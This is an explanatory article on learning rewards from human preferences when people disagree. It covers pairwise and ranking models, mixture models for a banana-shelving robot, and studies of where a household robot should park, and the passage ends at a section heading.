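# Learning human preferences when people want different things

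## How machines learn goals from people's choices, and what they assume

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for goals that nobody can write down exactly. A computer infers what people want from their choices, demonstrations or corrections, and developers then train a machine to provide it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise a clean table, but defining one in terms of a robot's sensor readings is hard, and a rough definition often produces behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied. Developers of language assistants have the same trouble defining tone, politeness and safety. They use a version of reward learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has become a standard stage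 in training large language models.

Most of these methods assume that all the data come from a single goal, so when two people answer the same question differently, the standard mathematics can only treat the difference as error. This is reasonable for many questions. If one answer names a country's current president and the other names a former one, hardly any rater has a personal reason to prefer the wrong name. The assumption is much less reasonable for how close a robot should come to a person in a corridor, because people may prefer different distances.

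### Rewards, and learning them from demonstrations

A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour that people want more. A policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its actions, and developers usually train it by trial and error to earn a high reward. A trajectory is a record of a machine's successive states and actions, such as a short clip of a robot arm reaching for a cup, which researchers can ask people to judge.

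Roboticists often build the reward from a few measurable features. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) writes the reward of a trajectory as a weighted sum of these features, so learning what a person wants means learning the weights. For a robot in a corridor, the features might be its distance from a pedestrian and the time it takes, and the weights then determine how many seconds an extra half metre of room is worth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, applies the same scheme to language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the features are hundreds or thousands of numbers from inside a neural network.

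The older route to a learned reward starts from demonstrations, and researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. A person performs the task, and an algorithm searches for the reward function under which that performance would have been a good choice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace the idea from control theory in the 1960s to a paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Early versions assumed a demonstrator who never makes a mistake. Later ones assume a "noisily rational" person, who is more likely to produce a trajectory the better it is:

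P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β × reward of the trajectory)

The rationality coefficient β represents how reliably the person acts on their own goal. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows only the best trajectories remain likely.

Researchers often leave β at 1 without checking. Ghosal and colleagues compared this default with a value fitted to a few calibration rounds, in which the algorithm was given the demonstrator's goal. They ran most of their tests in simulated grid worlds where the reward depends on the colour of each square. When the simulated people acted very erratically, the fitted value gave clearly better results, close to those with the true β. Overestimating people's reliability also did more damage than underestimating it, because the algorithm then treats each slip as strong evidence for a goal the person does not have.

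### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A person who cannot steer a robot arm with seven joints can still say which of two attempts looks better. In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses which of two behaviours or answers they prefer. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy produced new trajectories as it trained on the latest estimate of the reward, people compared clips from those trajectories, and a neural network updated the estimate using all the comparisons so far. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

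To turn choices into numbers, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one option:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore determine rewards only relative to one another.

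Analysts fit the rewards by maximum likelihood. They multiply together the probabilities the formula gives to people's answers and find the rewards that make the product largest (in practice they add logarithms, which gives the same rewards). If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B and there are no other options, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is ln(60/40), about 0.41, and the formula returns exactly 60%. With more options, the same few rewards must fit every pair at once, so the match is usually only approximate.

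The formula assumes a shared goal because the reward r(A) depends only on A, not on who answered, so everyone's answers go into one product with the same r. The same assumption applies to demonstrations from several people if an algorithm explains them all with one set of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that this implies all annotators, the people who supply the answers, share one preference mechanism. The result is a pooled reward, a single reward function fitted to many people's answers as if they shared a goal. Pooling is still the normal practice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes most RLHF methods as assuming one underlying reward, so disagreement counts as noise.

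One common fix is to give each annotator a separate β. Annotators can then differ in how reliably they follow the reward, but they all still share a single reward. If β cannot be negative, someone who consistently wants the opposite of the majority gets a β near zero, the same as someone who answers at random.

### Four reasons why answers conflict

Plain error is the only kind of conflict that the standard model covers. People slip or stop paying attention, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, however obvious the question. People also make more errors when the options are nearly the same. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Collecting more answers resolves this kind of conflict, because random errors bring the split closer to 50:50 but do not change which option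 is chosen more often.

Collecting more answers does not resolve disagreement between people who have different goals. If one pedestrian wants a robot to hurry past and another wants it to keep away, both answers are correct, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how many people want each.

A single person can also produce the split, because their goals change with the situation. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a user who switches between two sets of weights depending on the surroundings. Fitting one reward to that user's comparisons makes the switching look like noise. The wording of a question can also affect what people choose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite the finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality.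 They argue that annotators often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient.

Some people cannot express the goal they have. Bıyık and colleagues list difficulties with demonstrations: robot arms with many joints are hard to operate, people act out of habit, and one study found that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A reward learned faithfully from their driving would give them a bolder car than they want. Questions can also be ambiguous, as when one rater takes "Which answer is more helpful?" to mean "more informative" and another takes it to mean "more comforting." Some raters have no view but must still pick. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study of public opinion in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and their answers on several issues were close to random.

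Their evidence comes from two collections of human ratings of AI output. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining ratings may not better reflect what people value, however, because inconsistent annotators may also hold different values from the rest.

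### What a 60:40 split leaves open

Suppose many people each answer one question anonymously, and 60% choose A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such answers reveal only the overall lean towards A, not its origin. At least three quite different populations would produce the same data. The percentages below follow from the paper's model.

| Behind the 60:40 split | Same person, asked twice, gives different answers | Two different people give different answers | Share who would tick "no preference" |
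|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always want A, 40% always want B | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always want A, 80% have no preference and toss a coin | 40% | 48% | 80% |

Anonymous either/or answers provide only the middle column, which is the same in every row. Asking the same person again provides the first column, and an option to abstain provides the last. The gap between the disagreement rates in the first and middle columns is exactly half of what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement, the part that comes from lasting differences between people. Using repeated answers requires annotator identity, a record of which answers came from the same person, and many datasets lack it or have removed it for privacy. Abstentions are easier to collect but easily discarded. In the 2017 experiments, contractors could mark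 two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those answers out of the data.

Developers can average out noise, but lasting disagreement calls for some kind of personalisation, and indecision calls for a better question. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule using only anonymous answers chose between these three responses at close to chance, while repeated questions and the option to abstain together made the choice reliable. However, they built the simulated data from their own proofs, which assume that a person's second answer depends on their lasting preference and not on a memory of the first. Real people remember their first answer, so they look more decided than they are. Repeating a question also fails to identify a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way.

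### A robot that passes people in a corridor

Suppose a robot learns a pooled reward from people's choices, and nobody makes a mistake. The robot can pass a person closely and fast (A), at medium distance (B), or widely and slowly (C). Sixty percent of people like A best and the other 40% like C best, but both groups find B nearly as good as their favorite.

| Way of passing | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 40% of people | Mean utility | Pooled reward |
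|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close and fast | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.27 |
| B: medium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: wide and slow | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.27 |

Everyone compares all three pairs and answers without error. The 60% choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, while the 40% make the opposite choice each time. Every pair therefore splits 60:40 in favour of the closer pass.

Now fit one Bradley–Terry reward to the three pairs, with equal weight on each. The pattern is symmetrical, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C; call it g. At the maximum of the likelihood, the wins that the formula predicts for each option must add up to the wins it actually had. A won 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C, so

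σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.2, which gives g ≈ 0.27

Fitted alone, each pair would give a gap of 0.41. Two such gaps in a row would predict that 69% prefer A to C, but only 60% do. The fit falls in between, predicting 57% for neighbouring options and 63% for A over C.

A policy that maximises this reward passes everyone closely and fast. That is the worst option for 40% of people, and it gives a mean utility of 0.6, while the medium pass would have given everyone 0.9. More answers would not change this, because the split would still be 60:40.

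The problem is that Bradley–Terry infers the strength of a preference from the size of the majority. The closer the split is to even, the smaller the gap in reward it infers. That works when the minority answers are mistakes, because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Here the size of the majority reflects only how many people belong to each group. When the robot moves from A to B, each person in the 60% loses 0.1 and each person in the 40% gains 0.9, yet their answers count equally. If the medium pass were worth 0.1 to everybody instead of 0.9, nobody's answers would change, but A would have the highest mean. No method can tell these two populations apart from the answers alone. The discussion of people who rate language assistants includes a general theorem on what pooled comparisons measure.

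The predicted 57% and 63% do not match the observed 60%, but the same mismatch would appear if everyone ranked A above B above C and answered wrongly 40% of the time on every pair. Suspecting that there are two groups does not always help either, because pairwise answers cannot always separate a mixture, as the example of the banana and the two shelves will show.

### A model for each person, or one compromise

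Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems serve people whose values and goals differ, instead of one averaged goal. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. A system can present all the reasonable answers to a question, adapt to the perspective of a particular person or group, or give each answer as often as a chosen population would. Presenting every reasonable answer suits a chatbot better than a robot, because a robot can pass a person in only one way at a time.

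Developers of a machine that has to act can respond in two broad ways. The first is to learn a separate model for each person or group. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person their own reward function in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the task is to infer a newcomer's reward function from a few of their answers. In the corridor example, if the robot can tell which kind of person is approaching, it would pass 60% of people closely and 40% at a wider distance, and everyone would get a utility of 1.

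The other response is to keep one behaviour for everybody and openly choose it as a compromise. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the formal version, in which a social choice rule (in effect, a voting system) picks one winner from each person's ranking of the options. The result depends on the rule. In the corridor example, a majority vote on each pair of options elects A. A rule that maximises mean utility selects B, as does one that protects the person who fares worst, but both require information about how much people care, which rankings don't contain. Impossibility results in voting theory show that no single rule has all the properties one would want.

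## Putting away a banana: two users who want different shelves

Learning a separate reward for each kind of person is fairly easy if every answer is labeled with the kind of person who gave it. Without labels, an algorithm has to work out the different goals from the answers alone. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, tried this with a Fetch, a one-armed robot on wheels that puts a banana on one of three shelves.

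The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off it. The top shelf has some space, but cooked meals usually go there. The bottom shelf has plenty of space, but it holds toys. Someone who likes fruit to stay together could reasonably choose the middle shelf. Someone who worries about bruised fruit could reasonably choose either of the others, depending on whether they would rather put the banana with meals or with toys. The researchers told participants that there was no correct choice.

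Myers and colleagues used a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of several reward functions and no label shows which. They did so because few tasks divide as cleanly as this one, where one could sort the answers by favourite shelf and fit a reward to each group. It is hard to say, for instance, where timid driving ends and aggressive driving begins. Fitting a separate reward to each person leaves little data per person, and it still fails when a usually timid driver is in a hurry.

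### From rewards to rankings

The researchers recorded 351 attempts on the real robot, varying the shelf, the speed, the grip on the banana and where it ended up. They described each attempt by 13 features, one of which records whether anything fell. The model has M goals, each a reward function with its own weights on these features. It also has M mixing proportions, which add up to 1 and give the share of answers that come from each goal. The algorithm has to learn both the weights and the proportions.

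Participants watched six attempts as short videos and ranked them from best to worst. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists, gives the probability of a ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. At each step,

P(option chosen next) = exp(reward of the option) / sum of exp(reward) over all options that remain

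Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole ranking. With only two options there is one step, and the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

Suppose one user's rewards are 2 for the top shelf, 1 for the middle and 0 for the bottom, while a second user's are the reverse. The first user gives the order top, middle, bottom with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the second gives it with probability 0.09 × 0.27 = 0.02. If the first user supplies 60% of the answers, the mixture model predicts this order 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 30% of the time. An answer with this order has a 97% chance of coming from the first user.

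The real algorithm isn't given these rewards, so it considers many candidate models, each a full set of weights and proportions. Before any answers arrive, the weights follow a normal distribution around zero and every split of the proportions is equally likely. After each new ranking, the algorithm updates the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed ranking under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. There are infinitely many candidates, so the algorithm samples 100 of them using random walks that visit probable candidates more often (the Metropolis–Hastings method). Myers and colleagues ran 100 separate walks and kept the last candidate from each, because a single long walk covered the plausible candidates unevenly.

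### Choosing the next question

People will rank only a limited number of videos, so the choice of questions matters. Bıyık notes in his thesis that a comparison carries far less information than a demonstration, which shows what the person does at every moment. One comparison yields at most 1 bit. A ranking of six attempts has 720 possible outcomes, so it can yield as much as 9.5 bits, but only if the attempts are well chosen.

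Myers and colleagues pick the set with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = present uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty for someone who knew the right candidate

Half the candidates might give answer A a 90% chance and answer B 10%, while the other half give the reverse. The two answers are then equally likely overall (1 bit of uncertainty). Knowing the right candidate would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so asking the question provides, on average, 0.53 bits of information about which candidate is right. If every candidate gives A a 50% chance, the answer is just as hard to predict but provides no information about which candidate is right. The answer is also uninformative if all candidates agree that 60% of answers will favour the top shelf, even though nobody can predict the next one with certainty.

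The 351 attempts can form about 2.5 trillion sets of six, too many to check, so the algorithm searches by swapping one attempt at a time and uses its 100 sampled candidates to estimate the gain. It looks only one question ahead, and Myers and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a series of questions close to the best possible one.

### Why comparisons in pairs can fail

Asking people to rank six videos is a lot to ask when a comparison takes a few seconds. Myers and colleagues did it because anonymous comparisons can hide the goals behind them. An example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, shows how, if we apply it to the shelves. The middle shelf has a reward of 0 for everyone, and there are two possible populations:

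- In population 1, half the people fear dropped fruit and give both other shelves a reward of +2. The other half want fruit kept with fruit and give both other shelves −2.
- In population 2, half the people give the top shelf +2 and the bottom shelf −2. The other half do the reverse.

| Answers | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top shelf preferred to bottom | 50% | 50% |
| Top shelf preferred to middle | 50% | 50% |
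| Bottom shelf preferred to middle | 50% | 50% |
| Middle shelf ranked second of three | 15% | 77% |

Every pair of shelves splits evenly in both populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two populations. A pooled reward would give all three shelves the same value, even though everyone has strong preferences. Rankings can distinguish the populations, because the middle shelf is a common second choice only in population 2. A ranking of three options contains three comparisons by the same person, and a ranking of six contains fifteen. Rankings therefore give some information about which comparisons came from the same person, even when nobody records who answered.

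Myers and colleagues concluded that methods based on pairwise comparisons cannot be extended to several goals, because there are cases where they fail. Zhang and colleagues later showed that this is too pessimistic for two goals. With three options, anonymous comparisons provide three percentages, but a two-goal mixture has five unknowns (two reward gaps for each goal and one proportion). With five options, there are ten percentages and nine unknowns. Having enough percentages doesn't guarantee a single solution, but Zhang and colleagues proved that there almost always is one with five or more options. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a 2026 review, gives the same threshold.

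This seems to contradict Saravanan and colleagues, who proved that anonymous either/or answers are not enough to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. But the two results rest on different assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues look at one question at a time and let people err in any pattern. Zhang and colleagues combine the answers to many questions and assume exactly two goals, errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula precisely, and unlimited data. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the inferred goals may be wrong too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that without such assumptions, even the average of people's rewards cannot be learned from anonymous preferences. Rankings are still the safer choice for a robot with fifteen answers to learn from.

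### How many goals a ranking can separate

Myers and colleagues took their condition for rankings from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. If people rank K options at a time, a mixture of M goals is generically identifiable when

M ≤ floor((K − 2) / 2)!

Here "floor" means rounding down, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1).

| Options per ranking (K) | floor((K − 2) / 2) | Goals covered (M) |
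|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0! = 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2! = 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3! = 6 |

A mixture is identifiable if only one set of goals and proportions could have produced the answers, given an unlimited supply of them. Swapping the goals' labels doesn't count as a difference. "Generically" allows for exceptions, but a mixture picked at random has zero probability of being one, just as three random points on a sheet of paper almost never lie on one line. With only three shelves, pairwise comparisons generally cannot separate two goals, because three percentages cannot determine five unknowns. With five or more shelves, they fail only in exceptional cases. The two populations above become such a case if everyone gives each extra shelf a reward of 0, because they depend on an exact balance between the two halves. Real populations will hardly ever be balanced so exactly, but separating the goals in a nearly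 balanced one would still take a great many answers.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For K = 4 the formula covers only one goal, yet Zhao and colleagues proved that rankings of four options always separate two goals. They also proved that with 2M − 1 options or fewer, some mixtures of M goals cannot be told apart. Three options are therefore not always enough for two goals, even though they were enough for the two populations above. The definition of "generically identifiable" in Myers and colleagues' paper leaves out the exceptions, which makes their general claim too strong. This error does not affect their main experiments, which use two goals and rankings of six options.

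### Simulated experts

Myers and colleagues compared a one-goal model with a two-goal model on 100 simulated pairs of experts with randomly drawn weights and proportions. Each pair answered 15 randomly chosen questions, ranking six trajectories each time. The error was the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones, summed over both experts. The two-goal model's error fell with more rankings. The one-goal model's median error stayed roughly flat, and its mean error rose erratically because of pairs whose goals were far apart.

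Part of this result was certain in advance. A single set of weights has the lowest error halfway between the two experts' weights, and that error is still half the squared distance between them, so more data could never bring it to zero. The simulated experts also answered using exactly the formula the algorithm assumes. The simulation therefore mainly shows that 15 rankings are enough for the two-goal model to make progress when all its assumptions hold.

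In a further simulation with 75 pairs, the researchers compared ways of choosing the questions, using the Fetch recordings and LunarLander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Information gain needed about 35% less data than random questions to predict new rankings equally well on LunarLander, and about 25% less on the Fetch task. An older method, volume removal, did worse than random questions on LunarLander. It tends to pick trajectories that are nearly alike, so people are as unsure of the answer as the robot is.

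### The user studies

Twenty-four people took part in the LunarLander study. Each question came with an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, chosen at random with 60:40 odds and hidden from the algorithm. The study tests whether the method can separate two tasks, but the goals were assigned rather than the participants' own.

The banana study did use people's own preferences. It had 26 participants in 13 pairs. For each question, a random draw decided which partner answered, again with 60:40 odds. Each pair ranked 15 sets chosen by information gain, 15 random sets, and 10 more that the researchers kept for evaluation. Participants in the LunarLander study did the same individually.

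Both studies mainly compared ways of choosing questions. On LunarLander, information gain needed 9 or 10 rankings to predict people's answers as well as 15 random ones did, or about 35% fewer. On the Fetch task, it learned faster at first, but random questions did nearly as well by the fifteenth ranking, and information gain needed only about 10% fewer rankings. Both differences were statistically significant. However, both methods used the two-goal model, so these results don't show whether two goals are needed to explain people's answers.

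The only evidence on that point from human data is a small comparison in the paper's appendix. The one-goal baseline adds up the features of every attempt that someone ranked first and rescales the total to a fixed length. The scores below are the average log probability that each model gave to the evaluation rankings, so scores closer to zero are better. Guessing at random among 720 orders would score −6.58, assuming natural logarithms.

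| Task | One-goal baseline | Two-goal model | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −8.23 | −5.91 | −6.58 |
| Banana on shelves | −5.21 | −4.70 | −6.58 |

The two-goal model is clearly better on LunarLander, but the baseline there does worse than guessing. The baseline ignores everything below first place and is not fitted to the rankings by maximum likelihood. A one-goal model with all its weights at zero would have scored −6.58, which closes more than two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the two-goal model. On the banana task, the two-goal model's lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), even against this crude baseline. Myers and colleagues also do not report how many of the 13 pairs disagreed about the shelf, and a second goal would add little for a pair who both preferred the top one. This study's case for two goals therefore depends on the logic of the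 task and on simulations, and hardly at all on the human data from the banana task.

### Limits, and what later work did about them

The user has to set the number of goals in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and comparing the fit. In a synthetic test with five true goals, models with three, five or seven goals all predicted rankings much better than a model with one, and five and seven did best. This is encouraging, but the test used rankings of six items, and for rankings of that length the condition they rely on covers only two goals.

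Good predictions do not prove that the goals are right, however. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an Irish election with five candidates. Earlier researchers had fitted four goals to voters' rankings and interpreted the goals as voting blocs. Rankings of five options cannot always determine four goals uniquely, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well. Some later methods avoid counting goals by using a latent user variable, a short list of numbers inferred from each person's answers. The section on inferring a new user's goal explains this variable.

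The 13 features are also fixed by hand. A person who minds the arm reaching over the toys cannot teach this to the robot, because no feature measures it. Adding a second goal doesn't help, because it only puts new weights on the same features. Later methods that build everyone's reward from shared components learn those components from data.

Ranking six videos is laborious, and covering six goals would require ranking eight. Myers and colleagues suggest that people could instead answer a series of comparisons or repeatedly pick the best remaining video, which is easier at each step but no less work overall. A theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) had already shown that, for two goals and four or more options, people need only name their top three in order. Zhang and colleagues' result on pairwise comparisons reduces the effort per answer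 further but requires far more answers. For language models, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend ternary (three-way) feedback when groups have different preferences.

The method's most serious limit for a working robot is that it does not identify the current user's goal. The robot may learn that 60% of answers favour the top shelf and 40% the bottom one, but when somebody hands it a banana, it cannot tell which shelf that person wants, just as the robot in the corridor cannot tell who is approaching. This problem did not arise in the simulations, because Myers and colleagues matched each learned reward to the expert it resembled most, then scored the policy trained on that reward by that expert's goal.

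With the mixture model, a robot could ask a newcomer one question before it acts. In the example with two users, a single ranking was enough to identify the first user with 97% confidence. Myers and colleagues did not test this approach. The central task in *In-Context Reward Adaptation* is to infer a newcomer's reward function from a few of their answers.

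## Social navigation: robots that move and park among people

A robot putting away a banana can ask its user a question first, but a robot moving around a building keeps meeting people it has never asked anything. They may disagree about how close it should come, how fast it should go, which side it should pass on, whether it may follow behind them, and where it may stand when idle.

Only some preferences about how robots move and park are matters of taste. Nobody wants a robot to run into them, so developers can treat avoiding collisions as a safety requirement that applies to everyone. Most people would also object to a robot that blocks a doorway, so keeping doorways clear is a shared norm. Where an idle robot should wait is a matter of taste, since some people want it against the wall and others want it in the open where they can see it. Developers who treat a norm as a taste will bother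 users with needless questions, and a single rule for matters of taste will impose the majority's wishes on everybody.

Researchers at Amazon have measured how much people disagree about where the robot Astro may stand. Astro is a wheeled household robot, less than knee-high, that waits near people when idle.

### Four annotators and a thousand parking spots

Marking every good and bad parking spot in a home is a lot of work for its owner. In *Teaching a Robot Where to Park*, Bryant, Etiene and colleagues (2023) tested whether paid annotators could judge other people's homes instead. Four members of an internal Amazon team, none with direct experience of Astro, rated 562 spots in four homes from 1 (Astro must not park there) to 5 (ideal). They rated each spot twice, first on the bare floor map the robot makes and, on another day, on a 3D colour image from a laser scan.

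All four annotators gave the same rating to only 18.1% of the spots, but their ratings usually differed only slightly. The four ratings of a spot had an average standard deviation of 0.68 on the maps and 0.60 on the images (ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would give about 0.7). The difference between the map and image ratings of the same spot was sometimes larger. It was at least two points for 91 spots, and the image rating was the lower one for all but two of them. Most of these large changes were near kitchens, doors, beds, tables and sofas, which the bare map does not show. This looks like a shared norm, because people lowered their rating of a spot once they could see that it blocked something.

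In a second experiment, the same annotators rated 1,000 spots in six other homes, using the bare map, the 3D image and a map with labels for doors and furniture. They gave 12,000 ratings in all.

| View | Average standard deviation of the four ratings | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Bare map | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Labelled map | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3D image | 0.98 | 0.34 |

Weighted kappa compares the differences between two people's ratings with the differences expected by chance. It squares each difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.45, the squared differences add up to 55% of what chance would produce.

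People agreed least about the 3D images, which showed the most detail but were also noisy and sometimes hard to interpret. Missing information about the room therefore can't explain all the disagreement. Bryant and colleagues attributed the rest to subjective differences in how people perceive and use space. Their data only partly support this, because nobody rated the same spot twice in the same view, so some of the disagreement may come from people rating inconsistently. The closest thing to a repeat rating is the comparison between the labelled map and the 3D image. The average rating differed by just 0.11 points between them, but only 51% of spots kept the same rating.

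Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in strictness. The annotators' median ratings differed significantly in four of the six homes, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same spot. Averaging their ratings does no harm in that case, but it does when people disagree about which spot is better. The researchers averaged all four ratings into one score for each spot, so two ratings of "excellent" and two of "very poor" give the same score as four of "cannot determine".

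### Owners who mark their own homes

Annotators who have never lived with the robot may also misjudge what will annoy its owner. Participants in the later Amazon studies had lived with Astro for at least two weeks. In *Where can I park my robot?*, Glas and Smart (2024) collected maps on which 34 Amazon employees had coloured the good and bad parking areas in their own homes, and used them to test a simple geometric model of whether a parked robot is in the way.

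The model estimates the main walking paths from the shape of the rooms and then compares the width of each gap with two thresholds:

- A gap narrower than robot width + human width is blocked wherever the robot parks.
- A gap at least as wide as robot width + 2 × human width is open, because a person can always pass on one side.

In between, the robot can park at the edge but not in the middle. "Human width" means the least space in which a person is comfortable passing the robot, so it depends on taste as well as body size. Glas and Smart nevertheless chose a single value for all 34 homes. They tried widths from 25 to 70 cm and found that 45 cm worked best overall. For a robot half a metre wide, this puts the thresholds at 95 cm and 1.4 m. The robot can then park anywhere in a 1.5 m gap, but the gap would have to be 1.7 m for someone who wants 60 cm to pass.

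Their main measure was spot quality. The model picks one spot in each room, which scores 1 if the owner's map marks it as good, 0 if bad and 0.5 if unmarked. Random choice scored 0.31 on average and the model scored 0.56. The highest possible score was 0.64, because the owners had marked no good spot in many rooms. The model closed 74% of the gap between random choice and the best possible result. The researchers chose the 45 cm value using the same maps, so the 74% may be slightly too high for new homes. But the result shows that one rule about walking paths covers much of what these owners wanted.

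### One parking model for 84 homes

*Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 84 people, all employees of a technical company. Participants again coloured maps of their own homes, and the researchers asked them to mark at least one good area in every room where possible. This produced labels for 47,618 spots, of which 42% were bad, 23% good and 35% unmarked. The researchers counted unmarked spots as neutral, although an owner may not have got round to colouring them.

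They trained a neural network that receives a square of the map, 3.2 m on each side, centred on a possible parking spot. The map shows walls, open floor and "clutter", which includes furniture. The network gives three probabilities, for bad, neutral and good, and combines them into one score:

score = 0 × P(bad) + ½ × P(neutral) + 1 × P(good)

Training penalised the network for giving a low probability to the owner's label for a spot and for choosing poorly within a room. The second penalty was the squared difference between the owner's score for the best available spot and the average score of the spots that the network favoured. For example, if an owner marked one spot good (1) and another bad (0), and the network favours both equally, the second penalty is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. It falls to zero as the network shifts its choice to the good spot.

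The network predicted the owners' labels better than the walking-path model did and chose slightly better spots. The two methods were equally good at judging whether a room had any acceptable spot. Average spot quality was 0.565, and the maximum was about 0.65. The researchers compared individual maps and found that the network had learned several widely shared norms. It gave low scores to whole hallways, even wide ones, and to short passages between rooms and dead ends such as bathrooms and tight corners. Owners rated these places poorly even though they can have plenty of space for someone to walk past.

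The results provide much less evidence about how well the model serves an owner who differs from the average. The network receives the map but no information about the owner, so the owner's taste is a hidden context that affects the answers. If two owners with similar living rooms want opposite things, the network can only learn how often each preference occurs. Spot quality had a standard deviation of 0.241, apparently across homes, so the model probably serves some owners much worse than others. Bryant and colleagues do not report whether the poorly served owners had unusual tastes. They also do not describe how they divided the homes between training and testing, which makes it hard to judge how well the model would do in a new home.

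Follow-up questions to some participants suggest that tastes differ. One wanted Astro always near a wall, where nobody would trip over it. Another preferred open space because "I prefer Astro is visible when people are around". But each person marked only their own home, and the homes differed in ways the maps don't capture. The researchers say their data cannot separate personal preference from the effects of the home.

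In the 2023 study, several people rated the same homes, but none of them lived there. The participants in the 2026 study had lived with the robot, but there was only one per home. According to the 2023 paper, Amazon's privacy rules prevent researchers from showing one customer's map to another. But the 2023 study also used floor plans from homes that did not belong to customers. If owners marked a few of these plans as well as their own, differences between owners on the same plan could not come from the layout.

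### What one parking score hides

Bryant and colleagues used three separate categories partly because some users may want a spot that others consider inappropriate. The network can represent this by giving high probabilities to both "good" and "bad". But the final score removes the distinction, as these made-up cases show.

| What owners think of a spot | P(bad) | P(neutral) | P(good) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
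| Everyone is neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half want it, half object | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% want it, 40% object | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A robot that picks the highest score would choose the third spot over the first, although 40% of owners object to the third and nobody objects to the first. This resembles the corridor example, except that the score here does measure average satisfaction. Whether the third spot is the right choice depends on how serious the objections are. If a frail person might trip there, the first spot is clearly better.

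The robot could avoid this without new data by ruling out any spot with a high P(bad). It could also ask its owner about spots where P(good) and P(bad) are both high, since knowing the owner's taste would help most there. Each owner marked hundreds of spots, and the data set keeps each owner's map separate, so it already contains a form of annotator identity. Researchers could use it to check whether an owner's labels in one room predict their labels in another better than the shared model does.

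### Ten raters teach a robot to pass people

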